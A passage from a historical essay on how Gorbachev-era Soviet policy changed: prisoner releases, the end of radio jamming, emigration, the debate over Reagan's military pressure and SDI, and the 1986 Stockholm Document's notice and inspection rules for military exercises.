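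Three days later he raised the subject in the Politburo. In the minutes, published by the Bukovsky Archives as *Political Prisoners & State criminals* (2016), he asks who is serving time for crimes that "Western propaganda classifies as political". The KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, counted 240 people, including spies and currency dealers as well as people who had distributed leaflets. He suggested freeing a third of them, then half, and keeping those released under surveillance. Nobody objected. Five of the nine men who might have led the country instead of Gorbachev were present, including Aliyev. So the Politburo did not have to be made up of reformers to release beaten opponents, though it may have needed a general secretary who would raise the question.

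On 9 December Ligachev, Chebrikov and the president of the Academy of Sciences recommended letting Sakharov return from Gorky, where he had been in exile since 1980. In their report, they warned that his apartment might again fill with foreign journalists and "anti-social elements", but they expected his return to have "fewer political costs" than his isolation, partly because people in the West were still interested in him (Bukovsky Archives, *Release Sakharov & Bonner*, 2017). They also hoped to keep him busy with science.

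Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group, had died the day before in Chistopol prison after a long hunger strike. Vesti iz SSSR's *The Death of Anatoly Marchenko* (2020) reports that Soviet representatives had recently been seeking political concessions from foreign organizations in return for his release. On 26 December the KGB proposed pardoning prisoners who promised in writing to stop their "hostile" activities. Its paper, in Bukovsky Archives' *Pardons for Dissidents* (2016), describes the plan as politically advantageous and as a way to emphasize the regime's humanism. It mentions the Helsinki groups only in a list of illegal organizations that the KGB had paralyzed.

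By 1 February 1987, 51 people had signed such promises and received pardons, out of 288 then serving sentences. Another 96 were in compulsory psychiatric treatment. These figures come from A Chronicle of Current Events' *Political Prisoners, 1 February 1987* (2019). Its translator also reports that Vladimir Bukovsky, a former prisoner, believed the authorities began freeing anyone who applied, with or without a promise, after Marchenko's death and the Western response. But the releases were far from complete, and in May Sakharov complained that they had slowed and called the required promises an attempt to save face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Laments Slowing of Political Prisoners' Releases*.

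The Vienna follow-up meeting, which opened on 4 November, may have sped up the releases. The Helsinki Commission's *Vienna Review Meeting of the CSCE* (1986) describes the most concentrated attack on Soviet human-rights abuses since 1975, which Soviet delegates tried to soften with gestures and promises. But the Politburo had approved the releases in principle almost six weeks before the meeting opened. These papers most clearly show a Soviet wish for better relations with the West, above all with Washington. Helsinki's influence was indirect. American officials asked for Orlov and Sakharov by name partly because activists had spent ten years making those names known.

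### Radio jamming

On 25 September, the day the Politburo discussed prisoners, Ligachev and Chebrikov also wrote to the Central Committee about foreign radio stations (*Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov*, 1986). They reported that the Soviet Union was jamming eight stations from 94 centers, at considerable expense and with uneven results. In the cities, local jamming worked only within about 30 kilometers. They recommended ending the jamming of the Voice of America, the BBC and two Asian stations, and using the freed equipment to jam Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe and the West German and Israeli stations more thoroughly.

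The government did roughly this. It stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and the Voice of America that May, and the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* reported that the freed transmitters were soon interfering with other stations. British experts estimated that jamming cost $1.2 billion a year. The government does not seem to have been carrying out the third basket, which made no exception for stations it disliked more.

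Morgan reports that Gorbachev told the Politburo that Helsinki's third basket obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming foreign broadcasts. He may have believed this. But Ligachev and Chebrikov had already recommended a partial halt on technical grounds, so the remark is better evidence that Gorbachev used Helsinki to persuade colleagues than that Helsinki was the original motive. The argument would have been most useful in the case of Radio Liberty, because even supporters of a partial halt wanted to keep jamming it.

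The Soviet Union stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988, a week before Gorbachev met Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush. Moscow gave no reason. In the Los Angeles Times article *Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture*, American officials linked the decision to the meeting, and the chairman of the station's supervisory board recalled Soviet officials admitting that jamming made them look foolish. The article also noted that ending the jamming removed a Western objection to a human-rights conference in Moscow.

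### The Moscow conference

Shevardnadze had proposed that conference at the start of the Vienna meeting in 1986. Many in the West took it for a stunt, and JTA's *Gorbachev's Potemkin Villages* compared the Soviet performance in Vienna with the sham villages of Catherine the Great's time. Soviet conduct at home gave the skeptics some support, because Gorbachev's allies wanted to host a discussion of human rights but were not yet willing to let citizens organize one. In December 1987, as Bukovsky Archives' *Stop "human rights" seminar* (2017) shows, Shevardnadze joined Chebrikov and Alexander Yakovlev, another leading reformer, in proposing to obstruct a human-rights seminar that the writer Lev Timofeyev and other activists planned to hold in Moscow, and the obstruction succeeded.

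The United States, Britain and Canada did not agree to the official conference until a few days before the Vienna meeting closed in January 1989. They agreed to attend only if Moscow released all political prisoners, looked favorably on old exit applications, put its new policies into law and let independent groups come to CSCE meetings. Zagorski writes that the Soviet leadership was ready to make concessions to get the conference, and that some of these concessions went into the Vienna document.

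Of all these acts, the Moscow conference was the one most nearly motivated by Helsinki, because only the CSCE could give the Soviet Union what it was asking for. Soviet leaders wanted recognition more than they wanted to fulfill an old promise, and the Politburo welcomed the agreement as a sign of trust in Gorbachev's reforms. Thomas's argument also starts with a government that wants recognition, but Brezhnev expected to get it without changing anything at home, while Gorbachev wanted it for changes he had already begun. At the CSCE meeting, Western governments could set conditions for it, which probably led him to go further and faster on some points than he otherwise would have.

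### Permission to leave

Travel had begun to get easier before the Vienna document. In a roundtable that Diplomatizzando reposted, Morgan says Gorbachev decided to relax the restrictions unilaterally when an earlier CSCE meeting on human contacts failed to reach agreement. In 1988, 108,000 people emigrated. The failed meeting may have prompted Gorbachev, but no new commitment obliged him to act.

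The Vienna document added deadlines. The Soviet Union had six months to review favorably all exit applications it had been refusing for more than five years. On 24 January 1989 the Politburo recommended that ministries apply the Vienna agreements at once, without waiting for new laws. A few hours later Soviet diplomats learned that someone had struck this recommendation from the statement for the evening television news. Shevardnadze had it restored.

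Soviet activists wanted to attend the events around a CSCE human-rights meeting in Paris that May. Rudolf Kuznetsov, the Interior Ministry official in charge of travel permits, insisted that Soviet law allowed such trips only with a private invitation, which the activists refused on principle to obtain. Diplomats cited the Politburo's resolution. After a long discussion, Kuznetsov offered to ignore the missing invitations if the Central Committee authorized the trips, and it did. Only a few activists, including Timofeyev, got to Paris, but officials had plainly used a CSCE commitment to overcome opposition inside the government. Zagorski was close to the diplomats he describes and may overrate their achievements, but he also reports how little they got elsewhere, which makes him more believable.

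The case of George Samoilovich shows how much still depended on Gorbachev personally. Samoilovich had been applying to emigrate since 1972 and now wanted cancer treatment in Britain. In March 1989 the British embassy asked about him under a new Vienna procedure for raising individual cases, and the KGB refused him again. The British then raised the case with Gorbachev shortly before his visit to London, and Samoilovich immediately received permission. Officials later refused to let his wife and son join him.

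The government met the six-month deadline. It reviewed 1,855 old refusals and let 1,556 of the applicants emigrate. Total emigration rose to 230,000 in 1989, far more than the Vienna list could account for. Changing the law was harder. Military ministries fought a proposed five-year limit on how long access to state secrets could delay a person's emigration, and party officials held up other drafts. The Supreme Soviet passed the exit law only on 20 May 1991 and postponed its entry into force until 1993, but the Soviet Union dissolved before then.

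## Did Western military pressure force the Soviet Union to change course?

Many Americans give Ronald Reagan more credit than Gorbachev for the change in Soviet policy, and Republicans still cite Reagan's pressure on Moscow as a model for dealing with China. Boot (2024), in *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war*, calls the idea that Reagan won the Cold War a myth that encourages mistaken policies. The Cipher Brief's *Reagan Did Win the Cold War* defended the idea the same year. If American weapons forced the Soviet retreat, Gorbachev's convictions mattered much less than Brown thinks, and so did any influence Helsinki had on them.

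### The Reagan victory school

*The end of the Cold War after 20 years* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2011) calls this view the "Reagan Victory School" and names the political scientist Henry Nau as a strong advocate. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Nau argues that Reagan wanted to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win an arms race without bankrupting their economy. Reagan therefore put off serious negotiations until American strength had recovered.

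ASCF, an American advocacy group, writes that Reagan pushed through a $1.6 trillion increase in defense spending over six years. That figure must be total spending, not the increase, because it averages about $267 billion a year, which was close to the whole defense budget in the mid-1980s.

In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe to offset the Soviet SS-20s that already threatened the region. The American missiles could in theory hit Soviet territory at very short notice. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes massive demonstrations against both sides' missiles. In March of that year Reagan had announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a partly space-based shield that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Nau calls SDI Reagan's "trump card" because it threatened Moscow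 with an arms race it could never win.

Nau's best evidence is a warning Gorbachev gave the Politburo before he had reached any arms agreement with Reagan. Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limits of our capabilities." The historian Melvyn Leffler rejects the victory school in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) but admits that many Soviet officials and officers said similar things.

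American pressure could have worked in two ways. The Soviet Union might have exhausted itself trying to keep up, or its leaders might have foreseen the cost and made concessions to avoid it.

### What SDI cost the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union did not try to match the build-up as a whole. Its military spending never rose fast enough to do so, as Knopf (2004) points out in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* The effect of SDI is harder to judge because writers on the subject have relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* observes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990.

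Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* finds that Soviet planners hardly reacted to SDI at first, although their government denounced it immediately. The commission in charge of military industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about the American program. An expert panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

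Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic, since an American program gave them a reason to ask for one of their own. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two huge packages of research, one on ground-based missile defenses and the other on weapons in space. The decision required the industry to have the technology for a shield ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, but it did not commit anyone to deploying it. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and the space package included nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher under development, even the Mir space station, probably because their managers wanted more secure funding. Most of the projects never got beyond paper. Podvig thinks it unlikely that the effort measurably strained the economy, contrary to the victory school's account of a ruinous response.

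Skif, a laser for attacking satellites from orbit, was one project that got past the planning stage. Work began in 1976, and in 1985 the government ordered the industry to fly a mock-up as early as 1986. But at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev demanded limits on testing missile defenses in space, and a Soviet test would have undermined his position. In February 1987 officials canceled every experiment on board that resembled a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment, and on 15 May the spacecraft failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

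Soviet engineers had found a cheaper response by then. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield, and in July 1987 the Defense Council received detailed plans. New engines would shorten the time when a rising missile was easiest to hit. Missiles could also rotate so that a laser would heat them less, or split into several targets early in flight. Other weapons would attack the American satellites. Most of these measures relied on proven technology and were fairly inexpensive. The Soviet Union never carried out the plans for its missiles, but Podvig argues that having them gave its leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts.

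SDI therefore did not exhaust the Soviet Union. It is harder to rule out that Soviet leaders made concessions because they feared future costs. Gorbachev's warning shows that he worried about another round of the arms race. But by mid-1987 the countermeasures had made SDI much less frightening, and according to Leffler, Gorbachev had doubted from the start that the Americans could sustain their build-up. He had some reason to doubt it, since Knopf reports that from 1983 until the end of Reagan's presidency, more Americans wanted to cut defense spending than to raise it. UC San Diego's *Evil Empire* recounts that the next administration replaced SDI with a much smaller system, which was still not ready when the Cold War ended.

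The participants' later statements do not settle the matter. Gorbachev said in 1999 that "we were not afraid of SDI", and Chernyaev thought American arms and rhetoric had perhaps played no role in Soviet decisions. Neither man would have wanted to admit giving in to threats. Kataev's papers are better evidence because officials wrote them for each other at the time. But Kataev worked with the arms industry, and his files cannot reveal everything that worried Gorbachev.

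### The 1987 missile treaty

The best example of successful pressure is the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington in December 1987, which eliminated both sides' intermediate-range land-based missiles. In 1981 Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Moscow refused, and walked out of the talks in November 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive. Four years later it accepted roughly the same deal. Jack Snyder (1988), in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, counted this among Gorbachev's substantial concessions. The deployments were probably necessary for the treaty, since without them the United States would have had no such missiles to give up in exchange for the Soviet ones. Soviet planners also took the missiles very seriously, going to great lengths to ensure that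 Moscow's defenses could intercept the new Pershing II.

But the missiles had been in place for years before Moscow agreed to the treaty. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, credits Reagan's re-election in November 1984 with bringing the Soviets back to the talks, and Nau largely agrees. Podvig finds that the Soviets came back with almost the same positions they had held in 1983. The Americans, however, had changed their position by agreeing to discuss weapons in space.

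At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large cuts in nuclear weapons on condition that Reagan limit SDI. When Reagan refused, Gorbachev withdrew the offer. A year later he signed the missile treaty without any limits on SDI, so Reagan's admirers can reasonably say that refusing to bargain worked. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders wanted arms reductions for their own reasons and saw SDI as an obstacle, which they could ignore once they had cheap countermeasures. He finds no sign that they ever considered trading strategic missiles for limits on SDI. But the Reykjavik offer looks rather like such a trade, and the timing doesn't fit his explanation well. Gorbachev separated the missile treaty from SDI in February 1987, about five months before the Defense Council received the countermeasure plans. The finished plans may have made it easier to sign in December, but they cannot explain why he dropped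 the condition. If he wanted the treaty for its own sake, Reagan's unchanged position on SDI was reason enough to drop it. In that case SDI delayed a treaty that the deployments in Europe had helped to produce.

### The tension of 1983

Pressure can also strengthen the people who want to resist it. According to Soviet sources that Knopf cites, the KGB became convinced in 1981 that the new American administration was serious about prevailing in a nuclear war. Andropov ordered his officers to watch for signs of a surprise attack. In the fall of 1983 the KGB concluded that American nuclear forces were on alert and might be about to strike. KGB officers apparently leaked this conclusion to the British and American governments, which took steps to calm Moscow.

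Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, believed that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the hardliners in the Politburo. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* quotes him to dispute the view that the buildup won the Cold War. Podvig's findings support Dobrynin's view. In July 1985 the arms industry got approval for nearly everything it wanted, partly because colleagues who doubted that missile defenses were wise had no alternative to offer. The summits gave them one, and as talks progressed, officials who favored arms control gained support and the industry's more exotic projects lost it.

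The hardliners' advantage did not last. Sixteen months after the walkout, the Politburo unanimously chose Gorbachev as leader. Knopf thinks the American revival helped prepare the way for him. In the 1970s Soviet leaders had believed that the "correlation of forces", their term for the overall trend in military, economic and political strength, favored socialism. The early 1980s discredited that belief and made other ideas easier to consider. This is plausible, but Soviet leaders also had plenty of evidence at home that the trend was against them. According to *Engaging the Evil Empire* (Miles 2020), they had already tried to reduce tensions in the first half of the decade, before Gorbachev took over, to gain economic breathing room.

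### Making it safe to retreat

A government that feels threatened usually holds on to its buffer territory. In *The Unravelling of the Cold War Settlement*, Deudney and Ikenberry (2009) therefore think the victory school's most important omission is why Soviet leaders thought they could safely leave Eastern Europe. They answer that the West had become much less dangerous to Russia than it had been for centuries. Western Europe was democratic, America's allies and institutions restrained its power, and nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from invasion. In *Pushing and pulling*, they add that military parity with the West also made Soviet leaders feel safer. If so, the Soviet Union's own military build-up may have made it easier to withdraw from Eastern Europe.

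Leffler gives more weight to Reagan's behavior. Reagan wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. He told his advisers that Gorbachev must not be forced "to eat crow". At the end of the Reykjavik summit, he begged Gorbachev to allow SDI tests as a personal favor. Gorbachev refused, but Chernyaev believed this was when Gorbachev became convinced that he and Reagan could work together. Gorbachev also thought Americans trusted Reagan enough to accept any deal he made. Reagan's reputation as a hardliner therefore helped the negotiations, though mainly by reassuring the Soviets that an agreement would last.

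Some of the reassurance came from outside government. Velikhov and his colleagues worked closely with American scientists and published skeptical reports on SDI. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Podvig lists him among the scholars who believe that American policy influenced Soviet changes without causing them. Like the Helsinki network, the scientists gave reformers in Moscow arguments to use against their colleagues.

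Timing is also a problem for the reassurance explanation. Western Europe had been democratic and nuclear weapons had deterred invasion for decades before Soviet leaders gave up anything. Reagan's friendliness was new, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, was more distant at first. In *Roundtable 12-4 on To Build a Better World* (introduced by Jervis, 2021), James Goldgeier recalls that Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was not sure in early 1989 that Gorbachev's changes were sincere. Gorbachev was furious at the delay in American support, yet that spring the Politburo secretly decided not to intervene in Eastern Europe. Either Reagan had already reassured Gorbachev enough, or by then Gorbachev did not need much reassurance from Washington.

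### Pressure followed by engagement

Pressure and reassurance may have worked best in sequence. In *Making the Unipolar Moment*, Brands quotes Reagan describing such a plan in 1981. The United States would first show that it could outbuild the Soviets, then propose that both sides reduce their weapons. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nau quotes with approval, argues that Reagan's hard line strained the Soviet system at its weakest and that Reagan turned toward conciliation before Gorbachev came to power.

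Leffler's evidence supports the second point. In November 1983, the month the missiles arrived, Reagan's senior officials agreed at a private breakfast that they should not seek military superiority or try to bring down the Soviet system. Miles (2021), in *Peace Through Strength and Quiet Diplomacy*, goes further and describes American policy as equal parts threats and inducements. Duke University's *Engaging the Evil Empire Book Launch with Prof Simon Miles* mentions secret channels that built trust between the two governments.

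Knopf explains that threats on their own so often fail because a government that expects its enemy to try to destroy it whatever it does has no reason to give way. Nau would partly agree, since he stresses that Reagan accompanied each threat with an offer. This sequence of threat and offer fits the missile treaty well, because the deployments gave the Soviets something to bargain for and later talks made the bargain acceptable. It fits SDI badly, because Reagan never traded SDI for anything and it mattered less to Moscow as the talks went on.

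### Which outcomes could pressure explain?

Military pressure can best explain Soviet retrenchment, though only some of it. It contributed to the missile treaty and, through American aid to the Afghan resistance, to the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Knopf notes that both American parties supported this aid, so another president would probably have given it too. Military pressure explains the troop cuts of December 1988 less well, because a leader giving ground under such pressure would have tried to get Western cuts in return, but Gorbachev asked for nothing.

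Military pressure explains very little about why East European governments fell in 1989. Reagan's defense secretary told him in 1981 that the United States could not defend Poland against a Soviet invasion without a great deal of help, and the weapons Reagan bought afterward did not protect demonstrators in Leipzig or Prague. Leffler points out that the revolutions, German unification and the Soviet collapse all came after Reagan left office. Military pressure could still have had a delayed effect, just as the 1975 Helsinki agreement could have had one fourteen years later, but it would have had to work mainly through Soviet retrenchment.

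Pressure does even less to explain why Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, since a threatened government would have had more reason to use them. Bush's caution fits their restraint better. Deborah Welch Larson, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that Bush avoided claiming credit for the fall of the Berlin Wall to avoid undermining Gorbachev.

American power mattered in the settlement of 1990. Goldgeier credits it with keeping West Germany close to American goals and preventing the Soviets from upsetting the negotiations. But the military build-up of the 1980s had added only a little to that power, which rested on an alliance the United States had led for forty years.

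Western weapons had even less to do with the Soviet breakup of 1991, which had mainly domestic causes. At most, pressure encouraged reforms that Gorbachev could not control. Robert Gates, who was deputy director of the CIA when Reagan left office in January 1989, later wrote that nobody in the American government was predicting at that time that the Soviet Union would dissolve.

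## Did military confidence-building matter more than human rights?

Governments that fear an attack hesitate to pull back their troops, so anything that reassured Soviet leaders may have made it easier for them to leave Eastern Europe. Besides its human-rights promises, the CSCE's Final Act contained a few confidence-building measures, which offered reassurance by letting states see what one another's armies were doing, without limiting their size. Confidence-building did little good until September 1986, when the CSCE states agreed on much stricter measures in the Stockholm Document. Mutz calls this agreement the CSCE's biggest success. He also thinks the conference neglected arms limits and relied too much on human rights, which he considers a poor basis for security.

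### How notice and inspection reduce fear

An army preparing for a military exercise does much of what it would do before an attack. Troops leave their barracks, trains carry tanks toward the border, and commanders test their radio links. A neighbor watching by satellite has to guess which it is seeing. It may be taken by surprise if it mistakes an attack for an exercise, but if it mistakes an exercise for an attack, it puts its own troops on alert, which gives the other side reason to worry too.

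Robert Barry, who led the American delegation in Stockholm, told Congress he thought annual forecasts and inspections together would allow every European state to tell whether military activity was routine, and to check for itself if it had doubts (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986).

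The Soviet exercise Zapad-81 shows how advance notice can help governments interpret troop movements. In September 1981, about 100,000 troops maneuvered in the western Soviet Union, while Solidarity had been challenging the Polish government for a year. Western governments complained that they had not received proper notice. They could see a large force near Poland, but it might have been training, trying to frighten the Poles or preparing to invade.

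Under the Stockholm rules, states could hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops only if they had announced it by 15 November two calendar years earlier. For Zapad-81, that deadline would have been in November 1979, before the strikes that produced Solidarity began in the summer of 1980. Meeting it would have been good evidence that the generals had not planned the exercise with Solidarity in mind. A second notice, 42 days before the start, would have given the area, the dates and the numbers of troops and tanks. The Soviet leadership could still have used the exercise as cover for an invasion. But if the notice had given a lower number and 130,000 troops had turned up, or if the troops had stayed in the field after the closing date, other governments would have known that something was wrong.

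Advance notice of troop movements is informative only if states usually give it. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 large troop movements are preparations for an attack, and that attackers announce half of these as exercises. If states announce 98 percent of their routine movements, about 200 routine movements and 5 attack preparations go unannounced. An unannounced movement then has about a 1 in 41 chance of being preparation for an attack, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for an announced one. If states announce only half of their routine movements, almost 5,000 go unannounced, along with the same 5 attack preparations. The chance that an unannounced movement is preparation for an attack is then 1 in 1,000, the same as if states gave no notice at all.

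Inspection makes a false announcement riskier. If a government disguises an attack as an exercise, foreign officers may come and count the tanks. If it turns them away, other governments can take the refusal as a warning.

### From the Final Act to the Stockholm Document

Compliance with the 1975 rules was patchy, and some of the worst lapses came when tension was highest. When challenged over the Zapad-81 exercise, the Soviet Union replied that it lay outside the 250-kilometer-deep strip of Soviet territory covered by the Final Act. In December 1980, as Warsaw Pact armies prepared maneuvers in Poland that could have turned into an invasion, the Soviet chief of staff expected to announce them with less than the required 21 days' notice. The Final Act allowed shorter notice for maneuvers arranged late, which were the kind that worried other governments.

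Communist governments were also reluctant to host observers. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1984), NATO countries invited observers to most of their major maneuvers, while the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to one in 1979. But the Americans also looked for ways around the rules. *Tanks participating in the Reforger 83 "military movement"* (2014), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, describes cables in which American officials hoped to avoid giving notice of Reforger, a large yearly NATO exercise, by calling it a "movement", for which notice was voluntary, instead of a "maneuver".

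The Stockholm Document closed most of these gaps. The table draws on the text and accompanying history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986).

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep | Everything west of the Urals |
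| Large transfers and concentrations of troops | Voluntary notice | Same rules as for exercises |
| Observers | Voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Forecast of the next year's activities | None | Due every 15 November |
| More than 40,000 troops | No restriction | Allowed only if in the yearly forecast |
| More than 75,000 troops | No restriction | Allowed only if announced by 15 November two calendar years earlier |
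| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

The last two restrictions on exercises required less notice than the one and two years that officials often cited. A state could list an exercise of 50,000 troops on 15 November and begin it in the first week of January.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to request an inspection. It had to give its reasons, but a dispute over them could not delay the visit. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours in the area they had chosen, with their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. No country could inspect the same state twice in a year. However, inspections also covered foreign troops in the area, so visits to Soviet forces in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia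 and Hungary counted toward those countries' quotas. In principle, other states could therefore inspect Soviet troops up to 15 times a year. A government could have tried to use up its quota with visits from friendly states, but in an annexed statement the states promised not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system.

The rules still had gaps, several of which suited NATO. Western negotiators wanted an exception for alerts, in which the troops get no warning, so that NATO could practice responding to a surprise attack. Neutral states proposed a ceiling on the size of exercises, but the Americans rejected it because NATO's were larger than the Warsaw Pact's. The rules also covered only field activities. NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which many historians connect with the Soviet war scare of that autumn, was mainly a rehearsal for headquarters staff, so the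 rules probably would not have covered it.

Barry made modest claims for the rules. When the commission asked what would stop Moscow from ignoring them as it had in 1981, he answered, "Nothing." He expected them to affect Soviet decisions in a future crisis "at the margin".

### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The Stockholm conference made no progress in its first eighteen months. Soviet delegates wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while NATO wanted rules about troops. In January 1986 Gorbachev said he could accept on-site inspection of arms control agreements, but his diplomats in Stockholm argued that inspection was not "appropriate" there because the conference was not negotiating arms control.

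In *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, Hotta (2021) attributes the change to three people. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West but had no definite plan. Eduard Shevardnadze, who replaced Gromyko as foreign minister in July 1985, had no diplomatic experience and listened to his staff more than Gromyko had. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief negotiator in Stockholm, therefore had more freedom. Together the three overcame resistance from the KGB and the military. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was decisive, although it had embarrassed the Soviet government over its secrecy.

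Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, opposed letting NATO officers inspect Soviet troops. Gorbachev overruled him and, at the end of August, had him go to Stockholm to announce the concession in person. Akhromeev objected to foreigners on Soviet soil, not to arms control in general. He and a small group of officers had drafted the plan for abolishing nuclear weapons that Gorbachev had published in January. Gorbachev had also weakened the military's position in the leadership. The defense minister was only a candidate member of the Politburo, although his two predecessors had been full members.

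NATO had left Gorbachev little choice if he wanted an agreement. Barry had made clear from the start that the United States would block any document without serious verification. He believed the Soviets took this threat seriously after the Americans rejected the final document of a CSCE meeting on human contacts in Bern that spring. Gorbachev also stood to gain from an agreement, because the Soviet government wanted the conference to move on to cuts in conventional forces.

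Soviet negotiators conceded the principle of inspection but insisted that the host country provide the aircraft for inspections from the air. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that NATO feared inspectors would get defective planes and suggested using planes from neutral countries. Two days before the deadline, *The New York Times* reported that Washington was ready to give way. Barry thought the leak hurt his position but doubted that he would have got neutral planes anyway. Under the final text, the inspecting and host states would choose the aircraft by mutual agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that negotiators spent many hours on procedures to make sure that inspectors could fly where they wanted. They stopped the conference clock on 19 September and finished on the 22nd.

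### The first inspections

The rules took effect on 1 January 1987, and the participants largely kept them. Mutz reports that Warsaw Pact countries invited Western observers more often in that first year than in the previous decade. American officers carried out the first inspection in late August, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. A year later four West German officers spent two days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

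The Swedish diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin points out that a few inspection visits a year could not have protected anyone from a surprise attack. He adds that military leaders in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had strongly resisted inspection. He thinks inspection mattered as a breakthrough in principle, because a state that opened itself to inspection gave others more reason to believe that it meant to keep its word.

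### The treaties of 1987 and 1990

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further than the Stockholm Document. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*, Americans would watch the Soviets count and dismantle 1,752 missiles, and each side could post inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories until 2001. The newspaper's *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988) reported that the treaty also allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. A Federation of American Scientists history of the inspections quotes a Soviet officer who said that American teams had made 108 visits to Soviet sites in the first six weeks. Under the Stockholm Document, that many inspections of the Soviet Union would have taken 36 years.

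The 23 members of the two alliances opened negotiations on conventional forces in March 1989, formally within the CSCE. The resulting treaty of November 1990 limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe and set similar limits on artillery, armored vehicles and aircraft. Its inspections started only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Escort Mission* describes the first Eastern inspection of American forces, which a Russian team carried out in Germany in August 1992.

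Many people at the time expected Stockholm to lead to such treaties. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presented Stockholm's compulsory inspections as a precedent for the nuclear and chemical weapons talks, and Barry thought the first inspections would help develop a model for the harder job of monitoring arms cuts. However, the order of events suggests that Stockholm and the missile treaty had a common cause. Gorbachev had offered inspection for arms control treaties months before he accepted it in Stockholm, so he did not need the Stockholm Document to show him it was possible. The encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* says the Soviets became more willing to make concessions at the time of Stockholm, but attributes the concessions to Gorbachev's wish to limit military competition. The missile treaty's negotiators also had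 little to copy from Stockholm, since counting missiles at a known base is a different task from searching a region for tanks.

The Stockholm agreement may still have made the missile treaty easier for Moscow to accept. After Akhromeev publicly announced that NATO officers could inspect Soviet divisions, his colleagues could hardly call inspection unthinkable. But this is a guess about arguments inside the general staff, and Gorbachev had already shown that he could overrule the general staff.

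The link to the 1990 treaty is stronger. Its negotiators dealt with the same armies in the same area, from the Atlantic to the Urals, and could build on several years of agreed definitions and inspections. The CSCE's Vienna meeting had also approved the talks. Still, the talks could succeed only if a Soviet leader accepted equal limits even though his side had far more tanks, and the Stockholm Document had not obliged him to do so.

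### Does inspection build trust or only record it?

A skeptic could say that confidence-building works only between governments that already trust each other. In the 1970s and early 1980s, when that trust was missing, the rules were weak and the Soviet Union evaded them. After Gorbachev decided to improve relations, the rules became strict and everyone followed them.

*To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, applies similar reasoning to the missile treaty. If American inspectors found nothing wrong, skeptics would conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence, so inspections would be most convincing to people who already expected compliance. It argues that the real safeguard was the Soviets' lack of any reason to cheat.

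The skeptic is right about a single visit to a small, easily hidden object. The argument is less convincing for large exercises, because nobody can hide 100,000 troops for long. Observers will see the troops anyway and want to know what they are for. A notice sent long before helps with that, even if they distrust the sender. The skeptic also overlooks the order of events in 1986. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that he did not expect much change in Soviet conduct on human rights, and its chairman openly doubted that Moscow would keep its new security commitments. These people had insisted on inspection because they did not trust the Soviet government.

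There is also some evidence that inspections changed the people who took part. The Los Angeles Times' *A Changing Relationship* reports that American and Soviet officers carrying out the missile treaty still regarded each other as potential enemies but found they could work together quite closely. However, few officers were involved, and by then their governments wanted them to get along. No crisis like that of 1981 arose under the Stockholm rules, so nobody knows whether they would have calmed one.

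### Did Moscow trade human rights for military security?

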